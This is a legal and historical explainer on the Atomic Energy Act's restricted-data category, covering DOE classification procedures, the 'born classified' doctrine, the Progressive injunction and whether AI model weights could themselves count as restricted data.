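# Restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act and whether AI model weights could be classified

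## What restricted data is, and what model weights are

Restricted data is a category in United States law for information about nuclear weapons, making the special materials they need, and producing nuclear energy. It comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. Most American government secrets are secret because an official decided they should be. For nuclear information, Congress wrote a definition instead, and the government has long held that anything that fits it is secret from the start, even if a private person worked it out without access to government files.

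A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. If a model has learned enough physics and engineering to write text that fits the definition of restricted data, the law might treat that text as restricted, and it might conceivably treat the weights that way too.

### The definition in the Act

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's edition of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* gives the current definition of restricted data in section 11(y). It covers "all data concerning" any of three subjects: the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the making of special nuclear material, and the generation of energy from such material. It excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

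The Act defines some of these terms elsewhere. Special nuclear material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. An atomic weapon is a device that uses atomic energy and is mainly intended as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A missile or aircraft that carries the device is not included if the two can be separated. "Design" includes plans, drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research data behind them. The Act does not define "data", although the rest of the definition depends on it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a short glossary entry, uses "information" instead.

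The definition is very broad. It covers the fuel and operation of ordinary power reactors as well as bombs, and it applies regardless of who produced the data, who owns it or how much harm its release would do. The government considers harm only when deciding whether to declassify data. Section 142 of the Act requires it to declassify data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Much reactor science is therefore public today because officials released it, not because it fell outside the definition.

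### Why Congress wrote it in 1946, and what changed in 1954

Physicists began nuclear secrecy in the United States before the government took much interest. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, traces it to February 1939, when Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back results on uranium fission. The first attempts failed, but in 1940 American scientists began to withhold papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. By June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers before journals printed them. The Army took over the work in 1942 and imposed far stricter rules on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic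 bombs. Each worker was to learn only what the job required.

After the war, Congress had to decide what should replace the Army's control. The first proposal, the May-Johnson Bill of October 1945, came from the War Department. It failed after many of the project's scientists objected to its military control and security provisions. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. His first draft would have left basic research free and restricted only "related technical information".

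Nobody could find a workable line between basic knowledge and practical know-how. One witness, W. H. Davis, told the Senate committee that they run into one another "in indescribable confusion". Spying was another reason for broad control. Hearings on the bill ran through February 1946, and *liminal 1946* (2013), a historical timeline, dates the first Soviet atomic spy ring to that month. Members of Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917, the general law against spying, protected nuclear information well enough. The Act that became law on August 1, 1946 therefore dropped McMahon's distinction and controlled nearly everything. It allowed a death sentence for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States, according to the text Udell reprinted in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976).

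The 1946 Act also moved atomic energy from the Army to a new civilian body, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The government then owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country and ran nearly all the research. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that almost all new nuclear information in those years was produced inside a secret government programme. A rule that made such information secret from the moment it was created therefore rarely affected anyone outside the programme.

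By 1954 Congress wanted private companies and other countries to take part in nuclear energy work. American companies hoped to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower had told the United Nations in his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech that the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the existing category of restricted data and changed its definition only slightly.

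| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | manufacture or utilization | design, manufacture, or utilization |
| Materials | production of fissionable material | production of special nuclear material |
| Energy | use of that material to produce power | use of that material to produce energy |
| Test for release | publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security | publication would pose no undue risk to the common defense and security |

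The change in the last row mattered most in practice. Almost any disclosure might have some adverse effect, so the 1946 test was hard to pass. Under the "undue risk" test, officials can weigh a small danger against the benefit of publication, and the 1954 Act added industrial progress and public understanding to the benefits that count. The Act also required the Commission to continuously review the whole category. Over the following decades, the government released large amounts of reactor information.

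Companies also gained a way to see restricted data that was still secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), a US business can still apply for a permit covering civil uses of atomic energy. The permit does not cover weapons design, and each employee who will see the material also needs a personal clearance.

### How it differs from ordinary classified information

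Ordinary classified information is called national security information, and the president sets its rules. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) describes a system that rests almost exclusively on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception. A president can rewrite those orders alone, but changing the definition of restricted data in section 11(y) takes an act of Congress.

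Under the current executive order, which President Obama issued in 2009, information can be classified only if an official with classifying authority decides to classify it and the information is owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. Restricted data does not have to meet these conditions. If an engineer designed a better radar at home, with no government contract or secret source, the design could not be classified under the order. If the same engineer worked out a detail of nuclear weapon design, the result would be restricted data from the moment of its creation, according to a reading of the Act that lawyers call "born classified", though they dispute how far the Act supports it. Such material is called privately generated restricted data.

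Formerly restricted data is still classified, despite its name. It is information, mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, that the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly removed from the restricted data category and protect much as they do national security information. Unclassified controlled nuclear information is not classified, but the Department of Energy may still limit its spread, for instance where it describes security at weapons plants.

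Restricted data is a category, which identifies the kind of information and the law that governs it. Confidential, Secret and Top Secret are levels, which indicate how much damage a leak could do. A document therefore carries both, as in "Secret Restricted Data". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) reserves Top Secret for restricted data whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret for serious damage. Confidential, the lowest level, requires only "undue risk to the common defense and security". The test for release uses the same phrase, so the government should declassify restricted data that is too harmless to be Confidential.

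### The Department of Energy and the NNSA

The Act still refers to "the Commission", but Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors. Authority over restricted data went first to a short-lived agency and then to the Department of Energy (DOE), which Congress created in 1977. The director of DOE's Office of Classification decides whether new nuclear information meets the definition of restricted data, but if the information was privately generated, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide personally.

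The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a separate part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, which *50 USC 2471* lists as national security laboratories, do its scientific work. The NNSA has the job of testing AI models for nuclear risk because its experts know what restricted data looks like. It can find that a model contains worrying information, but another part of DOE decides whether that information is restricted.

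### Model weights and how developers release them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, short pieces that are often whole words, and at each step calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The surrounding code is fairly short and similar across models. If one model is good at chemistry and another is bad at it, the difference is almost entirely in the weights.

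Training sets their values. They begin as random numbers. The computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and scores the result. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T and a set of weights θ, the usual score is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over every token in the passage. The score is high when the model gave a low probability to what actually came next. Calculus then shows which way to nudge each weight to bring the score down, and the computer moves all of them a small step in that direction:

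θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

with η setting the size of the step. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, often trillions of tokens. They then train the model further on chosen examples and graded answers, so that it responds helpfully to questions and turns down some requests.

Training produces a file of numbers, and someone who opened it could not point to the ones that hold a given fact. Yet the model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text word for word, which is called memorisation. It can also combine things it learned from many sources into a statement that none of them contained, which is called synthesis. Synthesis matters here because a model trained entirely on public documents might still produce information that is not public.

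The file is easy to move. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model or train it further, including to stop it from refusing requests.

Developers handle the file in one of two ways. With a closed-weight model they keep it on servers they control, and users send in questions and get back answers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example. The developer can filter what goes in and out, ban a user, or replace the model overnight. With an open-weight model, such as Llama 2, which Meta released that July, anyone who accepts the licence can download the file. Researchers can then study the model closely and businesses can run it without sending their data to anyone. The developer gives up control in exchange, since it cannot call back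 copies that are already on other people's machines. (Open-weight does not mean that everything is open: many developers publish the weights and keep the training text to themselves.)

DOE's regulations, which were not written with weights files in mind, distinguish information from the matter that contains it. Information is facts, data or knowledge, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". Classified matter is anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals classified information". In a paper report on a weapon design, the design is the information and the report is the matter. A weights file is harder to fit into these categories because reading it reveals nothing about weapons, but running the model with the right question might reveal a good deal.

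Suppose a company trains a model only on public text, and a government tester gets it to write a paragraph that fits the definition in section 11(y). On the born-classified reading, that paragraph is restricted data. The company still has the 140-gigabyte file of weights that produced it, and may already have put a copy online. Is a file that can reproduce restricted data itself restricted data?

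## How nuclear information enters and leaves the restricted category

Whether a weights file could be restricted data depends first on how information becomes restricted, and on whether an official has to decide that it is. The Act only partly answers this. Section 142 is titled "Classification and declassification of Restricted Data" in the U.S. Code, but it contains no procedure for classifying anything. It provides for declassifying data already "within the definition", so data that meet the definition stay restricted even if nobody has examined them. This is probably the best support in the text for the born-classified reading.

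DOE set the remaining rules in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It issued the first version in 1997 and replaced it with the current version in December 2018.

### From a new result to a marked document

If a physicist at a weapons laboratory obtains a new result on a subject within the definition of restricted data, the result is "presumed classified" under the Code of Federal Regulations until the director of DOE's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination".

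The director first rules out prohibited reasons for classification. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to spare someone embarrassment or to restrain competition, and they may not classify information that bears solely on health and safety. The director then consults a list of presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations, some of which appear here.

| Presumed restricted | Presumed unclassified |
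|---|---|
| Detailed designs and specifications of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and other basic science |
| Details of the critical steps in producing nuclear materials | General descriptions of those production processes |
| Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors do not need or share | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except uranium enrichment |
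| Vulnerabilities of US nuclear weapons | Generic effects of nuclear weapons |

The presumptions are only a starting point. A new engineering result is not automatically open just because engineering is in the right-hand column. The two columns overlap, because a detailed weapon design consists of physics and engineering.

The director must then consider seven criteria. One is whether knowledgeable people already know the information so widely that classifying it would make the whole classification system look less credible. Others concern the harm publication might do, such as exposing a weakness in an American weapon, helping another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, or damaging foreign relations. The director must also consider what publication would do for public education, economic growth and the cost of government programmes. The regulation doesn't assign weights to the criteria.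 If "significant doubt" remains about the need to classify the information, the director cannot classify it.

The regulation also adds a condition missing from the statutory definition. To classify new information, DOE must reasonably expect its unauthorised release to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. Under the Act alone, harm matters only in decisions to remove information from the restricted category, but under Part 1045 it also matters in decisions to add it, at least for information that reaches the director. Doubt therefore favours secrecy before the determination but release during it.

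DOE records its decisions in classification guides, detailed written instructions on whether particular pieces of information are classified and at what level. Most of the daily work is done by trained employees called derivative classifiers, who compare a document with the relevant guide and mark it accordingly. They cannot restrict information merely because it looks dangerous to them. If no guide covers the information, the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to pass the question up. The director then has 30 days to say whether existing guidance already applies, and must report the result of any new determination within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, anyone holding the document must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data.

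People outside the system cannot consult the classification guides that settle hard cases inside the government. Many of the guides are classified, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to limit even unclassified DOE guides to people with a need to know. A private researcher has only the broad words of the Act and the published presumptions.

### Public facts in a classified combination

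A document can be restricted even if every fact in it is unclassified. Part 1045 provides for this in two ways, association and compilation.

Classification by association applies to a particular connection between facts. For example, a project's name and purpose might each be public, while a sentence connecting them is classified. Classification by compilation is broader and vaguer. It can apply when the "selection, arrangement, or completeness" of a large number of unclassified items adds enough value to justify classifying the collection. A derivative classifier can make that decision if a guide covers the compilation; otherwise, the director decides. Classifiers never mark such a document paragraph by paragraph, presumably because no single paragraph is classified on its own.

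This makes it harder to argue in defence that the information was already public. Ordinary espionage law has sometimes been more lenient. In *United States v. Heine*, a federal appeals court in 1945 reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. He had drawn on magazines, books, catalogues, letters and conversations, including some with attendants at the New York World's Fair. The court stressed that these sources were lawfully open to anyone willing to do the work.

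A 1978 decision went the other way. A researcher wanted names that the government had deleted from files on the killing of Martin Luther King Jr., and argued that they were public because he could work out many of them. The court disagreed, saying that an expert's ability to piece something together did not put it in the public domain. The House Committee on Government Operations discussed both cases in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), its investigation of how far the government could make private work secret. Neither case involved restricted data, so they show only that judges have not treated all information assembled from public sources alike.

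Part 1045 contains one limit. The director can decide that new information in a subject DOE has already declassified warrants restriction, but not if that information has spread widely in the open literature.

### What has to happen before private work is restricted

For work done outside the government, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides instead of the director. Part 1045 requires them to make the decision in writing and forbids them to delegate it. DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. The older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), had the same basic requirements.

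DOE must make a formal decision before it classifies private information, but it does not have to publish a notice until afterward. The information's status before the Secretary signs that decision is harder to determine.

The wording of Part 1045 suggests that private information does not start out classified. The regulation says that DOE "may classify" such information, which would be odd wording if it were already classified. The regulation also defines classified information as information "determined to be" restricted data, so someone apparently has to make that determination.

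The Act suggests that private information within its definition of Restricted Data is classified from the start. The definition has no exception for private work, and Part 1045 repeats it in full. The regulation also presumes that new information within the definition is classified while a decision is pending. DOE cannot narrow a statute by regulation. On this born-classified reading, the Secretary's signature confirms a status the information already had.

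The first view fits the regulation better, while the second fits the Act better. The signature matters in practice under either view. DOE's rule lets only two officials decide whether information is restricted data, so without a signature a prosecutor would have to accuse someone of mishandling restricted data that neither official had identified as such. That would be an awkward case to bring, though the Act might still support it. The automatic rule is therefore less automatic for private work than its nickname suggests, but an author could not safely treat a missing signature as permission to publish.

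It is also unclear whether the author must ask permission. Part 1045 applies to any person, including a company, who generates information that could be restricted data. Anyone who produces or holds a document that potentially contains restricted data must have DOE review it before releasing it publicly, a requirement that, read literally, covers a hobbyist with a website.

In 1980, before Part 1045 existed, DOE officials described a much weaker power. They told the House Committee on Government Operations that no statute prohibited merely possessing restricted data, and that it was especially complicated to require advance review from private researchers who had never had access to such data. The committee concluded that private citizens could not be required to submit their work. Part 1045's penalties do little to change that. For breaches other than misclassifying information, the regulation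 mentions only administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand or dismissal, which mean little to someone with no government job or contract.

As the committee explained, anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must either file a patent application, which DOE can inspect, or report the invention to DOE within six months.

The requirement for the Secretary's signature could also disappear without any change to the Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made dozens of its regulations expire unless officials renewed them. Most would have expired after one year, but Part 1045 was in a smaller group given five years because those regulations protect classified information, staff and facilities. It would have expired on July 13, 2031. The department withdrew the rule on July 9, 2026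 after critical comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but the department's identical proposal was still pending. If Part 1045 lapsed, the definition of restricted data would remain in force, and applying it to private work would no longer require the Secretary's personal decision.

### The argument over "born classified"

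In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its lawyers wrote that the article could be restricted data even if it was the writer's original work. They argued that Congress had wanted such information "classified at birth" so that nobody could release it before the government "had the opportunity to assess its importance". The phrase "born classified" does not appear in section 11(y) or section 142.

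That last point justifies holding information back temporarily so that an official can examine it, but does not obviously justify keeping it secret indefinitely if no official ever does. Part 1045 later took much the same approach to new information, which is presumed secret until the initial determination.

DOE defended the stronger version before the House committee. In June 1980 it sent the committee *The "Born-Classified" Concept in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, a study by Richard Hewlett, the Atomic Energy Commission's longtime historian, which the committee printed as an appendix. In its covering letter, DOE argued that the concept was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been just after the Second World War. It cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1978 law as evidence that Congress and the president were worried about weapons spreading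 to more countries and groups.

The danger was real, but it does not settle what Congress meant in 1946 or 1954. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 Act continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. A rule that restricted information without anyone having to classify it made sense for people who already had clearances and worked under such controls. The wording of the definition allows the rule to be extended to outsiders, but the circumstances in which Congress wrote it do not show that anyone thought hard about doing so.

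Critics also objected that the rule gave people no fair way of knowing when they were breaking it. A writer who knows that an article concerns nuclear weapons may not be able to tell whether DOE has declassified a particular fact in it, especially when the guides are closed to the public. The magazine's lawyers argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague for this reason, and too broad because it covered information regardless of where it came from or whether it was already public.

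At the House hearings, Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented news organisations, suggested an exception for information in the public domain, provided that the test was how much the public actually knew and not whether an official had declassified it. Congress would have had to amend section 11(y) to create this exception, which the definition still lacks. The exception would not have helped someone who worked out something new, even entirely from public physics, because the public would not already have known it.

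The judge in the *Progressive* case did not expressly decide whether information can be born classified. The House committee thought he had arguably accepted the idea tacitly, because he rejected claims that the Act was vague and overbroad. If so, DOE has tacit support from one district court.

### Private work the government has restricted

In an early example from the committee's report, the physicist Keith Brueckner, of the private company KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled nuclear fusion on July 13, 1970. The government treated the application as restricted data from the time he filed it, and that October the Patent Office put it under a secrecy order, which blocks a patent and forbids disclosure of the invention. The Atomic Energy Commission declassified the application in 1974.

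The Patent Office then refused Brueckner's application under a different part of the Act, which bans patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. DOE took Brueckner's side. In June 1980 an appeals court ruled that the pellets, which had been classified ten years earlier, could be patented because they had a use outside weapons.

The more famous case of John Aristotle Phillips is harder to interpret. In 1976, as a Princeton undergraduate, he wrote a physics paper outlining a design for a plutonium bomb from public sources. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper and gave it an A, and newspapers made Phillips a celebrity. Accounts differ on what happened to the paper. A common version is that the FBI confiscated it, and some add that the government classified it. Confiscation and classification are separate acts, but people retelling the story could easily have confused them.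 Checking the Federal Register would not settle the question, because DOE's rule requiring a notice came two decades later. The case shows that a student could get the government's attention with library research, but it is weak evidence that anyone formally applied the Act to his paper.

Patent files better show how often officials found restricted data in private hands. In 1980 DOE was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications. Eric Fygi, its deputy general counsel, told the committee that officials first asked whether such an application contained restricted data, and that the answer almost always decided the matter. Staff could remember only one exception in 14 years. These applications did not necessarily come from lone inventors, since a company that owned one could also have cleared employees or earlier government work. Still, DOE and its predecessors evidently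 found restricted data in private applications routinely, and patent confidentiality kept most of this out of public view.

The clearest public example since then is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that the Australian company Silex Systems developed. In June 2001 DOE announced in the Federal Register that certain privately generated information about an isotope separation process was restricted data. DOE roughly followed the procedure in Part 1045, making a formal determination and then publishing a notice with very little in it. Given the patent orders, it may be safer to call SILEX the only well-known case with a public announcement, though writers often call it the only known case of the government using the Act this way.

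SILEX is a narrower precedent than it first appears. The work concerned enrichment, which the definition of Restricted Data covers as production of special nuclear material. Part 1045 presumes that civilian reactor technology is open, but that presumption does not extend to enrichment. The government could also deal directly with an identifiable company, and DOE did not have to track down an anonymous author or recover something that thousands of people had already copied.

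### Getting out, and getting back in

Restricted data never becomes public just because it is old. Ordinary classified documents can have a date or event that triggers their release, but the Code of Federal Regulations rules this out for restricted data and requires "positive action by an authorized person". DOE's director of environment, health, safety and security decides whether to declassify information, using the same seven criteria. Once information is declassified, other authorised staff can release documents that contain it after checking them against the guides.

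Anyone can propose that DOE declassify information. People with access to restricted data can also formally challenge a classification, and may appeal to DOE if their own agency has not responded within 180 days. DOE makes the final decision on these appeals. An interagency panel outside DOE hears appeals about national security information, but it has no authority over restricted data.

Section 142 has a separate route for information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons. DOE and the Defense Department must agree to release it, and the president decides if they cannot agree. In 1992 Congress also allowed the president to publish restricted data about the American stockpile if the former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States agreed to do the same. Congress repealed that provision in 1994.

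Returning declassified information to the restricted category is much harder. In a letter to the House committee in June 1980, Fygi doubted that DOE could reclassify information once an authorised official had properly declassified it. The Act did not mention any such power. A single declassification decision could also change the status of thousands of documents, and their contents would soon reach the public, so reclassifying the information would accomplish little. Fygi distinguished this from a clerical mistake, because restricted data in a document wrongly stamped "unclassified" has never been declassified.

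Congress later created a limited way to move information back into the restricted data category from formerly restricted data, the category that DOE and the Defense Department protect jointly. In August 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked for an amendment because some sensitive weapon design information was in the jointly protected category and needed stronger protection. At the time, the Act barred DOE from moving it back, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* (2012).

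The amendment became law on January 2, 2013. The two departments can now return weapon design information to the restricted category if they jointly find that the reasons for removing it no longer apply or have weakened, that it would be better protected as restricted data, and that the change serves national security. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence have a similar power over information about other countries' nuclear programmes.

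Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, expected the change to have a negligible immediate effect on the public, because both categories were already secret. The change is more useful for what it suggests about the Act's limits. If DOE needed new legislation to move information from one classified category to another, its power to retrieve information it has deliberately released looks doubtful. The 2013 amendment did not grant that power.

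### Leaks and the no-comment policy

A leak does not declassify restricted data, so information can be publicly available and still restricted. If a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, Part 1045 requires DOE to consider declassifying the information, but it remains restricted until DOE decides to do so.

Courts have accepted a similar distinction for other secrets. In *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), a federal appeals court reasoned that readers treat rumours and anonymous reports as uncertain, but that a statement from an official in a position to know removes the doubt. The court acknowledged that some information might be so widely known and believed that official confirmation would add nothing.

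DOE's no-comment policy follows the same reasoning. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to restricted data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy or classification of suspected restricted data in the open literature, or help a reader separate correct claims from wrong ones. A new document that copies such material must also be reviewed, because the open literature may contain information that is still classified.

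A document can stay classified after it has been published. In April 1979 four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government had itself released classified information in the *Progressive* case. Officials classified the letter and kept it classified until March 19, 1980, the day before a House hearing on the subject. By then, according to a reporter who questioned DOE about it, nationally circulated publications had printed the whole text. DOE answered that it was no longer trying to control the letter's distribution.

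The policy of not commenting also conflicts with any attempt to suppress a publication. Silence leaves readers to guess whether an article is right, but to win an injunction, the government has to persuade a judge that the article is dangerous, which usually means showing that it is substantially correct. In 1979 it filed public statements from Defense Secretary Harold Brown and a weapons consultant that showed this, and the House committee asked why the government had abandoned its policy to authenticate the work it wanted to suppress.

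## The Progressive case and how the Act is enforced

The government can prosecute people who pass on restricted data or ask a court to forbid a disclosure before it happens. In March 1979 it obtained an injunction that kept *The Progressive* from printing an article for about six months. The case ended before any appeals court ruled on the injunction.

### Crimes and injunctions

The main offence is in section 2274 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It applies to anyone who has restricted data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to another person. It covers any document, sketch, photograph, plan, model, instrument, note or information "involving or incorporating" restricted data. "Model" presumably meant a physical model when Congress wrote this in 1954. The penalty depends on the person's state of mind.

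| Section | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating restricted data, or attempting or conspiring to | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2274(b) | The same | Reason to believe someone will use the data to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
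| 2275 | Acquiring restricted data, or attempting or conspiring to | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2277 | Communication to an unauthorised person by current or former officials, service members, contractors, licensees or their employees | Knowing communication, with knowledge or reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |
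| 2280 | Any violation of the Act or its regulations, past or imminent | None of its own | A court order |

Section 2275 has no "reason to believe" provision. Someone who acquires restricted data out of curiosity does not commit that offence, which is consistent with what DOE officials told the House committee about mere possession.

Section 2277 applies to insiders and does not require any expectation of harm. The U.S. Code defines insiders by their role, whether or not they ever held a clearance. Read literally, the definition includes a software company that once had a contract with any federal agency. Section 2276 covers tampering with or destroying restricted documents used in government-backed nuclear work, with intent to injure the country or help another one. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276.

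Congress removed the death penalty from these offences in 1969 and raised most of the fines in 1999. That year's amendment set the fine under section 2274(b) at $500,000, five times the fine for deliberately harming the country. A year later Congress cut it to $50,000 and backdated the change, so the higher figure was probably a drafting mistake.

Section 2280 instead lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction if DOE judges that someone "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. The section also covers breaches of regulations and orders issued under the Act. Anyone who disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court. The government does not have to persuade a jury or prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but it must show that the conduct it wants to stop would be a violation. To stop a publication under section 2274(b), it must therefore show that the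 publisher has "reason to believe" the data will be used in one of the prohibited ways. Section 2279 also allows the government to use other laws, such as the Espionage Act.

Before 1979, nobody knew whether section 2274 applied to the press. The only reported cases under it concerned espionage, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. In 1973, the legal scholars Edgar and Schmidt searched the Act's legislative history and found nothing on whether publishing counts as communicating.

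### From a manuscript to a lawsuit

*The Progressive*, a magazine based in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons, to write about the hydrogen bomb. He titled the article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson's essay on how the Act might apply to AI, he used published sources and interviewed scientists and DOE employees. The government did not argue that he had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen them for him. Morland wanted ordinary citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the secrecy around them did not work.

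DOE learned of the article from the magazine itself. Judge Robert Warren, who heard the case, set out the order of events in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). On February 27 the department received a copy with a letter from the managing editor, Samuel Day, who said that it contained technical information about weapon design and asked officials to check its accuracy. DOE's classification director and an assistant secretary decided that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data. (Under the current regulation neither of them could make that decision about private work.)

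On March 1 and 2, DOE officials told the editors that publication would be illegal and would help other countries. They offered to help rewrite the restricted passages so the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer answered on March 7 that the magazine would print the whole article unless the government promptly got a restraining order. The government sued the next day. Warren granted a temporary order on March 9 and heard arguments for a longer one on March 26.

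### The argument about joining public facts

The magazine maintained that any diligent person could find everything in the article from public sources. Government lawyers conceded that some of it was public but said that it also had a core of unpublished information. They also argued, much more broadly, that even information from public sources could be restricted if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. They said the danger lay in explaining "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

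This argument has some merit. Suppose two correct ideas are in print, but in different places and among dozens of wrong guesses. A reader who finds both may not realise they are correct or that they belong together. A writer who picks them out and connects them has told that reader something new, even though each idea was already public. Warren accepted that this takes skill, and he gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Publishing the photograph did not give every reader Taylor's result.

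One reply is that if a freelance writer could make the connections, a foreign weapons programme could too. Experts disagreed about how hard that would be. In affidavits printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one wrote that everything in the article appeared to follow from well-known physical principles, while another wrote that analysing public material would not necessarily lead anyone to all the essential principles. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose affidavit the government submitted, did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew the article's main concepts. Warren decided not to appoint his own panel of experts because he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions.

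Warren concluded that the article would not be a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but that it might save a medium-sized country some time. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the information was not that easy to find. This is weak evidence, because he had just said that building the weapon takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists, and those requirements could explain the small number of countries just as well.

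Warren also probably did not adopt the government's broad claim. The House Committee on Government Operations thought he had treated Morland's compilation and analysis of the information as decisive, but Warren also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He later explained that possibly two of its three key concepts had been available when he issued the injunction, but the third had not. Because the article contained an unpublished concept, it was more than a new arrangement of public facts, and Warren could rule for the government without accepting the broad claim. The case is therefore much better authority for restricting a privately discovered secret than for restricting a combination of published facts.

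### Why Warren stopped publication

Warren was convinced that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes publishing in a magazine, and he found that the Act, as applied to this case, was neither vague nor overbroad. He gave almost no reasons for either conclusion.

Warren spent more time on prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court had suggested a narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). It wrote that nobody would question that a government at war could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. Warren thought the same reasoning now applied to hydrogen-bomb information, because machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers and a nuclear war could start without warning.

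The analogy is strained. A published sailing date endangers a particular ship within days. By Warren's own account, the article might help some unnamed country finish a long industrial project sooner, and harm would follow only if that country then used the weapon or threatened to use it.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the Pentagon Papers were about past events, the government had shown little likely harm from them beyond embarrassment, and, most important to him, no statute specifically covered them. In 1971 Justice White had voted against the government "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", and the government's lawyers now argued that the Atomic Energy Act provided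 that authorization.

The magazine's lawyers answered that the Act was neither express nor appropriately limited. The Act bans communicating restricted data but does not specifically prohibit publishing it, and the lawyers considered its definition of restricted data too broad. Warren accepted the government's argument and added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute. His ruling therefore does not depend entirely on the Act, though it is hard to know how much he would have relied on that alternative without the Act.

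He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe First Amendment rights but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

This reasoning is difficult to confine to one case because it depends on which outcome would be worse, not on how likely each one is. Even a tiny chance of catastrophe could justify almost any restraint. Warren's language about likelihood also varied. He wrote in his discussion of the evidence that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, but his formal findings stated that publication "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage, which is close to the standard Justice Stewart had set in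 1971.

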